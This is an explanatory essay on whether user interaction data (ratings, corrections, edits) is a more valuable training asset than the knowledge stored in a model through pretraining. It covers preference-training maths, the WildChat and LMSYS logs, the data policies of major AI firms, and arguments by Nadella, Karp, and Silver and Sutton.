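# Are user interactions a more valuable training asset than the knowledge already in an AI model?

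## What models learn from, and what "more valuable" can mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, coding assistants, and software agents that carry out office tasks all run on such models. Companies train the models mostly on text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers, and computer code. They also use a much smaller amount of examples and judgments that teach the model to answer people well.

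People who use the finished product also supply judgments. They rephrase a question that the model misread, correct an error, press a thumbs-up button, keep one suggested edit and delete the next, or give up and close the window. Interaction data is the record of these actions, together with the prompts and answers. Some executives and researchers now consider it more valuable than the general knowledge a model learns from text, while others think the reverse. They are often arguing about different things, because "more valuable" has several meanings and the two assets do different jobs in training.

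### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining. An algorithm shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the right token becomes slightly more probable next time. Nobody has to label the text. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and ways of arguing, because these help it predict the next token. The model's knowledge is stored in its weights.

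Few companies publish how much data they train on, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the amounts for each stage. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion more in mid-training, which used more carefully chosen long documents, reasoning, code, and records of agents at work. Pretraining used most of the computing power, and the team credits it with most of the model's knowledge. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining text were machine-generated.

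The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is nearly useless to talk to. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made from a Llama 3.1 base, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models contained the fact, but their answers differed because of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining to make it useful.

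Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on worked examples, each a prompt with a good answer. Preference training and reinforcement learning come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers alternating between such methods and tests until the model meets their specification. These stages use little data compared with pretraining. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, needed about 10,000 worked examples, comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 used about a million examples and a million comparisons. Post-training can also use far less computing than pretraining. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took 147,000 processor-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. That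 share has been rising since, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to current practice.

### What one preference pair changes

Worked examples show a model what to write, but they are poorly suited to showing that one acceptable answer is better than another. For that, developers use preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a good one.

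In an imagined case, a lawyer asks a model for a clause limiting a software supplier's liability under English law. The model's draft, B, caps all liability at one year's fees. The lawyer changes it to A, which excludes death and personal injury caused by negligence from the cap, because English law does not let a contract limit liability for those. The edit creates a preference pair in which A is preferred to B.

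The classic next step is to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer and expresses the prediction as a score. Developers usually make it from the language model itself, so it starts with the same stored knowledge. If r(A) and r(B) are its scores for the two clauses, the standard formula (the Bradley-Terry model) turns them into the probability that a judge picks A:

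P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give 50%. Since only the difference matters, adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the result.

Suppose the reward model starts out scoring A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. The gap is −0.5, so the formula gives A only a 38% chance of being chosen, although the lawyer chose A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the lawyer's choice. Here it is 0.97, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce it. After this pair and many like it, the scores might be 1.1 and 0.1, which would make the gap 1, the probability 73% and the penalty 0.31. The push that each further pair exerts on the gap would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.27, so similar pairs change the reward model less as it learns the preference.

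Now the language model itself has to change. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more probable. A second term in the calculation, whose strength developers set with a number called β, penalises drift away from the starting model. Lambert derives the best solution to this trade-off, and it comes down to a multiplication:

new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

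If the model previously wrote one A-type clause for every three B-type clauses and β is 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of A by about 7.4, raising its share from 25% to 71%. A real training run only approaches that solution in many small steps, and a single lawyer's pair among hundreds of thousands changes the weights very little.

But because training multiplies an answer's starting probability, an answer that starts at zero stays there. A smaller β makes the multiplier larger, but a clause can't get a score if the model never writes it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" for that reason.

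Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the same pair to favour A over B more strongly than a frozen copy of itself does. DPO adjusts the model more when it has the order wrong. With either method, the pair records only that somebody ranked A above B. Both answers may be wrong, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeler may reward a confident answer that is false.

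### Mechanical checks, borrowed answers and fresh data

Some tasks don't need a judge. A short program can check whether a model's answer for the sum of the primes below 20 is 77, and a software test can run a function that is supposed to return Fibonacci numbers. Such a check gives a verifiable reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and takes very little compute to repeat. If every attempt at a problem passes, or every attempt fails, the algorithm has no difference to learn from. Many teams therefore sample, say, 16 attempts per problem beforehand and keep the problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. No comparable check exists for the lawyer's clause, because a program can confirm that it contains the word "negligence" but not that it would hold up in court.

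Developers can also train a model, the student, on the outputs of a better model, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it copies part of the teacher's knowledge and behaviour to the student. In the simplest form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to imitate them. In a newer form, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades each token. Lambert judges that machine-written answers have largely replaced human ones in supervised fine-tuning, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

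Judgments of a model's answers become less useful as the model changes. Each model has its own habits, so a judgment of another model's answers may concern mistakes that this one never makes. For preference training, developers want on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model they are training, but in practice they settle for data from a closely related model. Such data is awkward to buy. A fairly small contract with a data vendor, at around $500,000, might provide weekly deliveries for six weeks, and developers discard much of the early material. A company with a popular product is better placed because its users react to its current model all day. The same log would be less useful to a competitor because it records reactions to a different model.

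### What a conversation contains

People often use "user data" to mean four different things, all of which appear in the lawyer's session. The first is the request, here for a clause in a software contract under English law. The second is the facts the user supplies, such as who the client is and that the two sides have agreed a cap of 150% of annual fees. The third is the user's judgment of the answer, which might be a typed complaint ("You can't cap injury claims here") or simply the edit. The fourth is the outcome, which includes whether the other side signs or strikes the clause out and, possibly years later, whether a court upholds it.

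Only the judgment and the outcome are feedback data, because only they are evidence of how good the answer was. The request shows what people want from the product and helps a developer choose training prompts. The client's details help the model with this one job. A company's large archive of requests and facts may therefore contain little feedback.

How much of the session reaches the company depends on the software the lawyer uses. A chat window records the request, the draft and any complaint. If the lawyer pastes the draft into a separate word processor and fixes it there, the log shows a conversation that ended after one answer, which looks much like satisfaction. A drafting tool with the model built in can record the exact words that changed. The company rarely learns the outcome, because the document is signed by email and any lawsuit comes years later.

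Suppose the log does hold the edited clause. It differs from the draft in two places, the exception for injury and the figure of 150%. The exception belongs in nearly every English contract of this kind, but the figure is specific to this deal. A model that learned to use the figure routinely would get worse at drafting and might expose a client's terms. The preference pair marks all of A as better without distinguishing the two changes. Training on thousands of edited contracts can partly separate them, because the exception recurs and the figure does not.

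A written complaint can show more precisely what was wrong with an answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) have the model rewrite its answer in light of the user's follow-up and pair the rewrite with the original. They drop the pair if the rewrite scores lower. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) compute the probability of each token in the original answer with and without the user's follow-up in context, then train the model on the difference. In their example, a user who wanted only YES or NO got "YES, water is wet" and complained. With the complaint in context, the filler words become less probable and the bare answer more probable.

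Both methods need a model that can already interpret the correction. To use "You can't cap injury claims here", a model relies on stored knowledge for the meaning of a liability cap, the fact that "here" means English law, the way lawyers usually word such an exception, and its place in the clause.

Training on the lawyer's finished text requires less existing ability from the model, because DPO or plain imitation can raise the probability of words that the model would not have written itself. The model can learn to reproduce the amended clause this way, but to apply the same point to a lease or a consultancy agreement, it has to understand the concept. Training with verifiable rewards also depends on what the model can already do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one reinforcement learning recipe that produced strong gains in reasoning on Qwen, a model family from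 Alibaba, and failed entirely on Llama. It attributes the difference to whether the base model already showed some self-correction for the training to reinforce.

### Four senses of "more valuable"

So the correction relies on stored knowledge. This doesn't show that stored knowledge is more valuable than user interactions, because "more valuable" can mean at least four different things.

| Sense | The question it asks |
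|---|---|
| Total contribution | How much of what the model can do would disappear without this material? |
| Marginal gain | How much better does the model get from the next unit of it? |
| Difficulty for a rival | How hard would a competitor find it to obtain the same thing? |
| Market price | What does a buyer actually pay? |

Which of two things is more valuable can depend on the measure, as economists' old example of water and diamonds shows. Adam Smith wrote that "Nothing is more useful than water: but it will purchase scarce any thing", while a diamond has hardly any use but buys a great deal. Tsang (2021), in *Three Ways of Looking at the Water-Diamond "Paradox"*, gives the textbook explanation. People cannot live without water, but they have plenty, so one more litre is worth little to them, whereas diamonds are scarce and one more is worth a lot. Water therefore has the larger total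 contribution, but a smaller marginal gain and a lower price.

Pretraining text contributes more to a model in total than any other data, since without it the model could not read the lawyer's complaint or act on it. By contrast, a model can become a decent assistant without data from real users, by training on feedback from paid annotators, automated checks and other models. But one more page of ordinary text adds next to nothing. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) treats it as well established that the marginal value of a single work in a massive training corpus is often close to zero, except in specialised collections whose curation, provenance or recency has value of its own. In the formal model of *Market Design for AI* (2026), the value of another piece of data approaches zero as the amount of similar data grows.

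The same reasoning applies to user feedback. The ten-thousandth request to make an answer shorter adds about as little as the ten-thousandth report of the same football match. If adding more interaction data improves a model much, the improvement must come from the part that differs from what the developer already has.

How hard a training asset is for a rival to obtain depends on whether its holder can keep others out. Data is nonrival, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves it intact for the next (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025, *The Economics of AI Training Data*). *K2-Horizon* is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and train further. Its pretraining data and code are also free, so a large body of stored knowledge is open to anyone with the machines to run it. Interaction logs stay on the servers of the company that runs the product. According to Lambert, the leading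 laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive moat, although academic work finds that machine-made preferences perform comparably.

Market price is the easiest sense of "more valuable" to quote and probably the worst guide to the other three. The deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list include HarperCollins books at $5,000 a title, Reddit's posts to Google for $60 million a year, and News Corp's journalism to OpenAI for more than $250 million over five years. These prices depend on the data's usefulness, but also on bargaining power and what the buyer already owns. Interaction data mostly has no price, because users grant the rights through terms of service and get a free or subsidised product in return. The lack of a price is therefore little evidence of how useful the data is to a model.

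Tsang points out that Smith's comparison of water and diamonds means nothing until somebody says how much water and what sort of diamond. A reservoir is worth more than most gems. Claims about the value of user data also need to specify what is being compared, and in what amounts. The next million conversations may well do more for a company's model than the next million web pages, even if every answer still relies mostly on knowledge already in the weights. Both can be true because the first concerns a flow of new material and the second a stock that the company already has.

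The lawyer's single correction scores differently on these four measures. Its total contribution is negligible. Its marginal gain is close to nothing if the model already includes the exception in 99 drafts out of 100, but perhaps worth having if the model omits it from three drafts in four and few lawyers have complained. A rival could get this one correction by hiring an English solicitor for an hour, but would struggle to assemble the edits of ten thousand solicitors doing real work for real clients. As for price, laboratories pay for this kind of expertise when they order it. Mercor, which connects them with specialists who write training data at an hourly rate, has annual revenue of about $450 million. The lawyer received nothing for the correction beyond the use of the product.

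## How feedback is collected from users

Companies can collect explicit feedback by asking for it, with a rating button or a choice between two answers. They can also infer implicit feedback from what people do or say next, such as keeping a suggested edit or asking the same question again. Asking interrupts the user, and most people have little reason to respond. Implicit feedback accumulates in every session without extra effort, but the company has to guess what it means because the user didn't intend it as a judgment.

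### Rating buttons and side-by-side choices

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a whole answer. If the lawyer had pressed thumbs-down on the draft clause, the developer would know something was wrong, but not whether the problem was the missing exception for injury, the size of the cap or the length. Developers usually log the surrounding conversation too, so a reviewer or another model can look for the reason.

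Ratings also come from a skewed group of users. Someone who is delighted or annoyed is probably more likely to rate an answer than someone who found it merely usable. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* describes models learning from thumbs ratings in aggregate. Combining many ratings evens out individual whims, but it still leaves out people who never rate anything.

A choice between two answers is more useful for training because it is already a preference pair. The best-known public source of such choices is the website Chatbot Arena. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes how a visitor to the site asks a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and ranks them. Because the models are anonymous, voters can't simply favour a brand they know.

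When a site asks visitors to vote for the better of two answers, they vote before using either one. A voter may prefer a liability clause that reads smoothly to one that would hold up in court, and the vote looks the same whether or not the voter knows any law. Visitors also come to test models rather than to get work done, and Liu and colleagues find more edge cases and ill-defined tasks in the site's conversations than in everyday chats. Some chat products offer a similar choice during real work. The requests are then genuine, but a person in a hurry may pick whichever answer is shorter or comes first.

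### Accepted code, surviving edits and copied answers

Coding assistants, like drafting tools with a built-in model, can log the user's edits. GitHub Copilot, for example, suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub may collect training data such as the suggestions the programmer accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the project's structure and how the programmer navigates it. From this context, a model developer can reconstruct the situation in which a programmer kept a suggestion.

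Whether a programmer accepts a code suggestion is often a poor guide to whether it was good. The programmer may accept ten lines because editing them is quicker than typing them, and then replace eight. Or they may reject correct code after starting on a different approach. Accepting takes about a second and happens before anyone has run the code, so acceptance mostly measures whether the suggestion looked right.

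The developer gets better evidence by comparing the file an hour or a week later, when the remaining lines have at least had a chance to fail. But code can stay in the file because nobody reopened it, or disappear because the customer cancelled the feature. Waiting longer gives more bugs time to surface, but it also gives these unrelated causes more time to affect the result, and the feedback becomes less relevant as the model changes.

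User actions in a chat window are weaker signals. Regenerating an answer suggests disappointment, but users also do it when they want more ideas, such as names for a cat. Copying an answer suggests that the user found it useful, but people also copy wrong answers to show a colleague or to look up the error.

### The words of the next message

The user's next message is often the richest implicit feedback in a chat log. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort it into five classes, which the lawyer's session can illustrate:

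- **Rephrasing.** The user repeats the request in other words: "I meant a clause that limits the supplier's liability, not the customer's."
- **Pointing out an error, with a correction.** "You can't cap injury claims here. Add an exception."
- **Pointing out an error, without a correction.** "That's wrong."
- **Asking for clarification.** The user asks for something the answer should have contained: "And what happens if there's a data breach?"
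- **Praise.** "Perfect, thanks."

Some classes of feedback tell a developer more than others. A correction shows what to change, while a bare complaint shows that the answer was bad but not why. A request for clarification is ambiguous because the answer may have been good but incomplete. Praise is easy to detect from its vocabulary, but it is rare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found nine cases in a hand-labelled set of about a hundred feedback messages.

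Nobody can label millions of messages by hand, so developers have another model label them. Liu and colleagues tested how well that works by labelling every follow-up message in 109 conversations themselves and giving the same task to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. Newer models presumably do better, but part of the difficulty is in the messages, since two of the researchers also disagreed at times. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which class it belonged to.

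Even correctly identified feedback may reflect the user's taste rather than a fault in the answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The message looks like a correction, but a model would get worse if it learned from it to make every pasta recipe vegan. The researchers therefore have a second model judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

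Users' tastes often differ. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 chatbot users from their conversations and found that 36% favoured concise answers and 50% expansive ones. A request to "make it shorter" is therefore good evidence of what that user wants, but not of what other users want.

Praise can also mislead because users sometimes give it to encourage a model to break its safety rules. Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts that led to praise on Chatbot Arena were attempts of this kind. Users who complained were mostly objecting to poor answers rather than refusals, since refusals made up less than 3% of the sampled answers and were no more common before a complaint than elsewhere.

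### What 1,000 messages yield

Jin and colleagues produced the best available count of user feedback by using the model GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public log of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Each category's share can be restated as a number of messages per 1,000.

| Kind of message | Share | Per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% | 271 |
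| New request | 40.40% | 404 |
| Renewed attempt with feedback | 26.51% | 265 |
| Renewed attempt without feedback | 4.77% | 48 |
| Praise | 1.25% | 12 or 13 |

About 675 of the 1,000 messages are simply requests. They are weak evidence about the previous answer, because a user may change the subject after getting what they needed or after giving up. Another 48 repeat the same prompt without feedback, much like pressing the regenerate button. A further 265 give some indication of what to change. These average 272 characters, against 725 for a first request, but the researchers consider them dense with meaning. They also outnumber praise by 21 to 1, so a developer who mines such a log learns far more about faults than about successes.

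The yield across the whole log is probably lower. Jin and colleagues describe sorting multi-turn conversations, and first requests make up 27.07% of the user messages, which implies about 3.7 user messages per conversation. They report an average of 2.54 for WildChat, which suggests that their count leaves out conversations with only one user message. Including them reduces the 265 to roughly 220.

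Detection errors further reduce the remaining feedback. A detector as accurate as GPT-4o-mini was in Liu and colleagues' tests would find about 95 of the 265 feedback messages and wrongly include about 60 that contained no feedback. The developer would still have to filter out messages like the vegan pasta example.

The definition of feedback changes the figures even more. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages, whereas Jin and colleagues classified only 36% of all follow-ups as renewed attempts with feedback. Some of the gap arises because the small sample contained unusually long conversations. The teams also classify rephrasing differently. Jin and colleagues count a substantially reformulated request as a new request, while Liu and colleagues treat rephrasing as a sign that the first answer failed. Both readings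 are plausible, because people rewrite a prompt both when the answer disappoints them and when it gives them a better idea.

Feedback is concentrated in long conversations. After the fifth turn, 83% of what users write is another attempt at the same request, with feedback. Much of the feedback therefore comes from a minority of persistent users, and a company that trains on all of it gives their habits extra weight.

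A low yield is not a serious obstacle for a large company. At the lower estimate, a service that receives ten million messages a day would still collect about 2.2 million that contain feedback. It could discard most of these and keep only the ones that are clear and new.

### Where the public logs come from

Outside researchers rarely see a company's logs, so the figures above come from two public collections. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the first, *WildChat*, by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their transcripts anonymously. The service ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that the collection has 1,039,785 conversations from April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024, mostly with the models GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Fewer than half are in English.

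Each WildChat conversation carries a country, a state and a scrambled version of the user's internet address, which lets researchers guess roughly which conversations came from the same person. The guess can be wrong because people in an office can share one address and a phone can use several. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. After some cleaning, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) counts 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses in this release, or about 1.4 per address, so it is of little use for following users over time. The later months also contain huge spikes in daily traffic that don't look like people chatting. To avoid most of that traffic, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses only conversations from before September 2024.

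Zheng and colleagues (2023) built the other collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, from Chatbot Arena and a demonstration site for Vicuna, an early open-weight chatbot. It holds a million conversations with 25 models, from up to 210,000 internet addresses according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). The release includes the text and the name of the model but not the votes, so researchers who want feedback have to find it in the users' words. They have little text to search, since the English conversations average just under two user messages each. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counts about 1.5 million such messages in 777,453 conversations, and also finds that these users tend to open with adversarial or explicit prompts.

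Of the two, WildChat is closer to everyday use, but both leave out many people. People who had never heard of Hugging Face were unlikely to find the free service, and those with confidential work, such as drafting a contract, had good reason to avoid it. Neither collection records edits in a document or a code editor. Most of these users were talking to chatbots from 2023 and 2024, so their complaints may have little in common with those of people who now give an agent a day's work. Jin and colleagues expect their percentages to change considerably as models improve.

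Requests in WildChat are more varied than those in two standard paid-annotation datasets, though only slightly more than those in the newer one, HelpSteer2. Jin and colleagues measured the average distance between the requests' embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, and got 0.865 for WildChat, 0.848 for HelpSteer2 and 0.751 for HH-RLHF.

### Which conversations a company may train on

A company that runs a chatbot doesn't need public collections of conversations, because it can collect them from its own users. Its terms mainly determine what it may do with them. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default.

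That was still the general pattern in late 2026. The table below draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the privacy pages of Microsoft and Meta, and an FAQ from xAI (2025), which makes the chatbot Grok. The storage terms for OpenAI and Meta are those King and colleagues found in 2025.

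| Company | Training on consumer chats | How a user can prevent it | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Data settings or privacy portal; Temporary Chat | No fixed limit |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Privacy settings; incognito chat | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| Google | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn the setting off; temporary chat | 18 months by default, 72 hours with the setting off |
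| Meta | Yes | Delete the chat; opt-out only in some regions | As long as Meta needs it |
| Microsoft | Yes, unless the user opts out | Copilot settings | 18 months by default |
| xAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | "Improve the model" setting; Private Chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |

Anthropic adopted this practice late. Until September 2025, it trained on a consumer's chats only if the person had explicitly agreed. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025), Anthropic asked people on the Free, Pro and Max plans to choose by October 8 whether to allow training on their chats. If they agree, Anthropic stores new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days. The terms also cover sessions with the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic presents the update as giving users a choice, whereas King and colleagues classify it as a switch from opt-in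 to opt-out.

Five years is long enough to develop a better detector than the one that first sorted the conversations and use it to search them again. The requests and corrections may still be useful by then, even if the judgments are out of date.

The companies differ in whose chats they exclude from training. Microsoft doesn't train on the chats of people who haven't signed in, signed-in users under 18, or anyone in certain countries, including Brazil, South Korea and Nigeria. According to xAI's 2025 answers, people who use Grok without logging in can't opt out in some regions outside the EU and the UK. Logged-in users could still opt out in November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms of service.

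Meta offers users the least control. Axios reported in *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) that in late 2024 Meta let people opt out of training only in Europe and Brazil, although it promised not to use deleted chats in future training. The data Meta collects from AI interactions includes prompts, answers, requested actions and feedback (Naidu, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, 2025). Meta doesn't train on private messages between friends unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, according to *Privacy Matters* (Clark, 2023), a company post that Meta amended in November 2025. One person in a chat can therefore make another person's messages available for training.

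Pressing a rating button can override a user's privacy settings. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around a rating even if the user has opted out, and xAI may use feedback that people volunteer after opting out. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's ID, and may train on it. When someone who has turned Keep Activity off gives feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of that person's chats, including uploaded files. A lawyer who had opted out could therefore share a client's details by pressing thumbs-down on one bad clause. These rules give companies unusually complete records, which contain the request, the answer, the user's rating and often the reason for it.

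All these terms describe what a company is allowed to do, which may differ from what it does. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gives xAI a score of 0 for disclosing which usage data goes into its models. Jennifer King, who led the study of privacy policies, told ABC News in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders don't know what companies remove from chats or how they clean them. The number of people using a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how many of their conversations are used in training.

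### Business accounts and GitHub's change

Paying organisations get different terms from consumers. Unless an organisation chooses to share its data, OpenAI doesn't train on anything from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Anthropic's consumer terms don't cover its work, government and education products, or API use through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft excludes organisational accounts from training, as well as conversations inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, even for home subscribers. xAI excludes its business customers, and Google may apply different terms to work and school accounts. King and colleagues call the result a two-tiered system, in which businesses get privacy by default, while consumers have to ask for it and may not be able to get it.

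GitHub also treats individual and business users differently. On April 24, 2026, it began training on Copilot interactions from users of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. It had already trained on data from Microsoft employees. Users who had earlier refused to share data for product improvement remained opted out. GitHub excludes its Business and Enterprise plans and any code repository that an enterprise owns. heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports that students and teachers who get the Pro plan free are also exempt.

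GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says that GitHub will not train on a private repository "at rest", meaning the files it stores. But when a programmer on an individual plan uses Copilot in that repository, GitHub may train on the prompts, suggestions and code snippets from the session. This data is probably more useful than the stored files because it includes the programmer's decisions as well as the code. GitHub may share it with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside model developers.

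Excluding business data from training deprives developers of much of the feedback that would be hardest to buy. A lawyer at a large firm probably uses a business account, or a drafting tool that reaches the model through an API. When the lawyer corrects a clause the model drafted, OpenAI or Anthropic may learn nothing from the correction unless the customer agrees to share it. The drafting tool's maker can still see the edit, but its contract with the firm determines whether it may use the edit for training. If the same lawyer used a free personal account with training left on, the model's developer would receive the request, the faulty draft and the lawyer's complaint about it.

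## Three answers and who gives them

The best-known argument for the value of interaction data comes from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. In *The Reverse Information Paradox*, an essay published in July 2026, he argues that firms give away their know-how each time an employee corrects a model. The essay drew 10 million views on X, according to The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice*. His warning is addressed to companies that pay for business accounts, although they can usually keep their chats out of training.

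Nadella is the most prominent person arguing that interactions are now the scarcer and more valuable asset. Many researchers who study training think that most of a model's ability comes from stored knowledge, and that feedback selects among things the model can already do. Others think feedback matters a great deal but doesn't have to come from users. Several people who argue publicly for these views also sell something that benefits from them.

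### Paying twice

Nadella starts from a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Anyone who tries to sell information risks giving it away. Suppose an engineer offers to sell a brewer a method for cutting the brewery's fuel bill by a fifth. The brewer can't judge what the method is worth without hearing it, but once the engineer has explained it, the brewer has no reason to pay. Patents solve part of the problem, because an inventor can disclose a method and still stop others from using it without a licence.

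Nadella argues that with AI, the buyer runs this risk. A firm has to share its own knowledge with the model to get good work from it, and share more to get better work. The firm therefore gives up proprietary knowledge as well as money, and he considers the knowledge more valuable. The seller keeps learning about the customer, who finds out little about what the seller has learned. A firm that doesn't know how much its corrections improve the seller's model can't say what they are worth, much as the brewer couldn't value a method he hadn't heard.

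Nadella thinks the knowledge escapes through "exhaust", his word for what a firm leaves behind as it works with a model. Exhaust includes prompts, agents' tool calls and, above all, employees' corrections of wrong answers, which he regards as the firm's concentrated know-how. He refers to the economist Friedrich Hayek to explain why no competitor could buy this know-how.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty and filling them. Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that such knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes daily, so no planning office can collect it. He concluded that the people on the spot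 should make the decisions.

The full case for interactions takes five steps:

1. A firm must reveal private knowledge to get good work from a model.
2. Models learn from the record of that work, and most of all from corrections.
3. Corrections contain knowledge of time and place that no competitor could buy.
4. General knowledge is becoming common, because anyone can download a model that trails the best ones by a few months.
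5. Material that is scarce and still improves a model is worth more than material every developer already has.

The essay covers the first three steps. In it, Nadella compares a customer's knowledge with the customer's money, not with the knowledge in a model. He came closer to that comparison in an earlier essay, in June 2026, which The Free Press Journal reported on. He wrote that the real opportunity lay more in building a learning loop on top of models than in picking the best one. He added that a company should be able to replace a "generalist" model and keep its "company veteran" expertise.

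This argument is about marginal gain and what rivals can obtain, so someone can accept all five steps and still agree that pretraining contributes far more to a model in total.

Hayek's argument only partly supports the case for user interactions, however. He thought that knowledge of time and place was hard to use centrally, partly because it applies to one case and soon goes out of date. The lawyer's 150% cap is knowledge of this kind, and training a general model on it would only introduce errors. The useful part of the edit is the exception for injury, which any English solicitor could supply. So the knowledge that is hardest to buy may also be the least useful to a developer.

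Nadella's argument works best for working habits that are common across a trade but that nobody has written down. An experienced insurance adjuster, for example, may know which documents to ask for before believing a claim. A developer might learn little of this from one insurer's corrections but could learn a lot from the corrections of fifty. Each insurer would regard the result as its own expertise.

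### Karp's complaint

Alex Karp, who runs the data software company Palantir, had made an angrier version of the argument about two weeks earlier, in CNBC's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026). He says customers lose their "alpha", an investors' term for returns above the market that he uses to mean whatever lets a firm beat its competitors. In his account, businesses pay for tokens that create no value for them, while the AI laboratories acquire the knowledge that makes those businesses valuable. He argues that the true cost of a model includes the value the customer's business loses.

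Karp is also suspicious of the laboratories' pricing, and wonders why they charge by the token if their product is so valuable. He says that if he could make a customer $1 billion tomorrow, he would ask for 30% of it. But sellers of general-purpose goods often charge by quantity. An electricity company doesn't ask an aluminium smelter for a share of its profits, because the company can't easily measure its own contribution and the smelter could buy power elsewhere. Per-token prices are therefore weak evidence that the laboratories are really after their customers' knowledge.

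His two complaints also partly conflict. If models absorbed customers' expertise as fast as he fears, they should soon become more useful to those customers. Both complaints could still be true for a while, since a developer can collect corrections for months before training a better model on them.

### The researchers' version

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reach a related conclusion from a different starting point. Silver led the team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that imitating humans can't produce a theorem no human has found. They conclude that further progress needs data that improves as the model does, and they expect it to come from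 the model's own experience of acting and observing the results. They predict that this experience will eventually dwarf the human data developers use today.

They illustrate the limits of stored knowledge with a thought experiment. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and changing their minds. A model that only learns from what people have written would learn their mistakes too.

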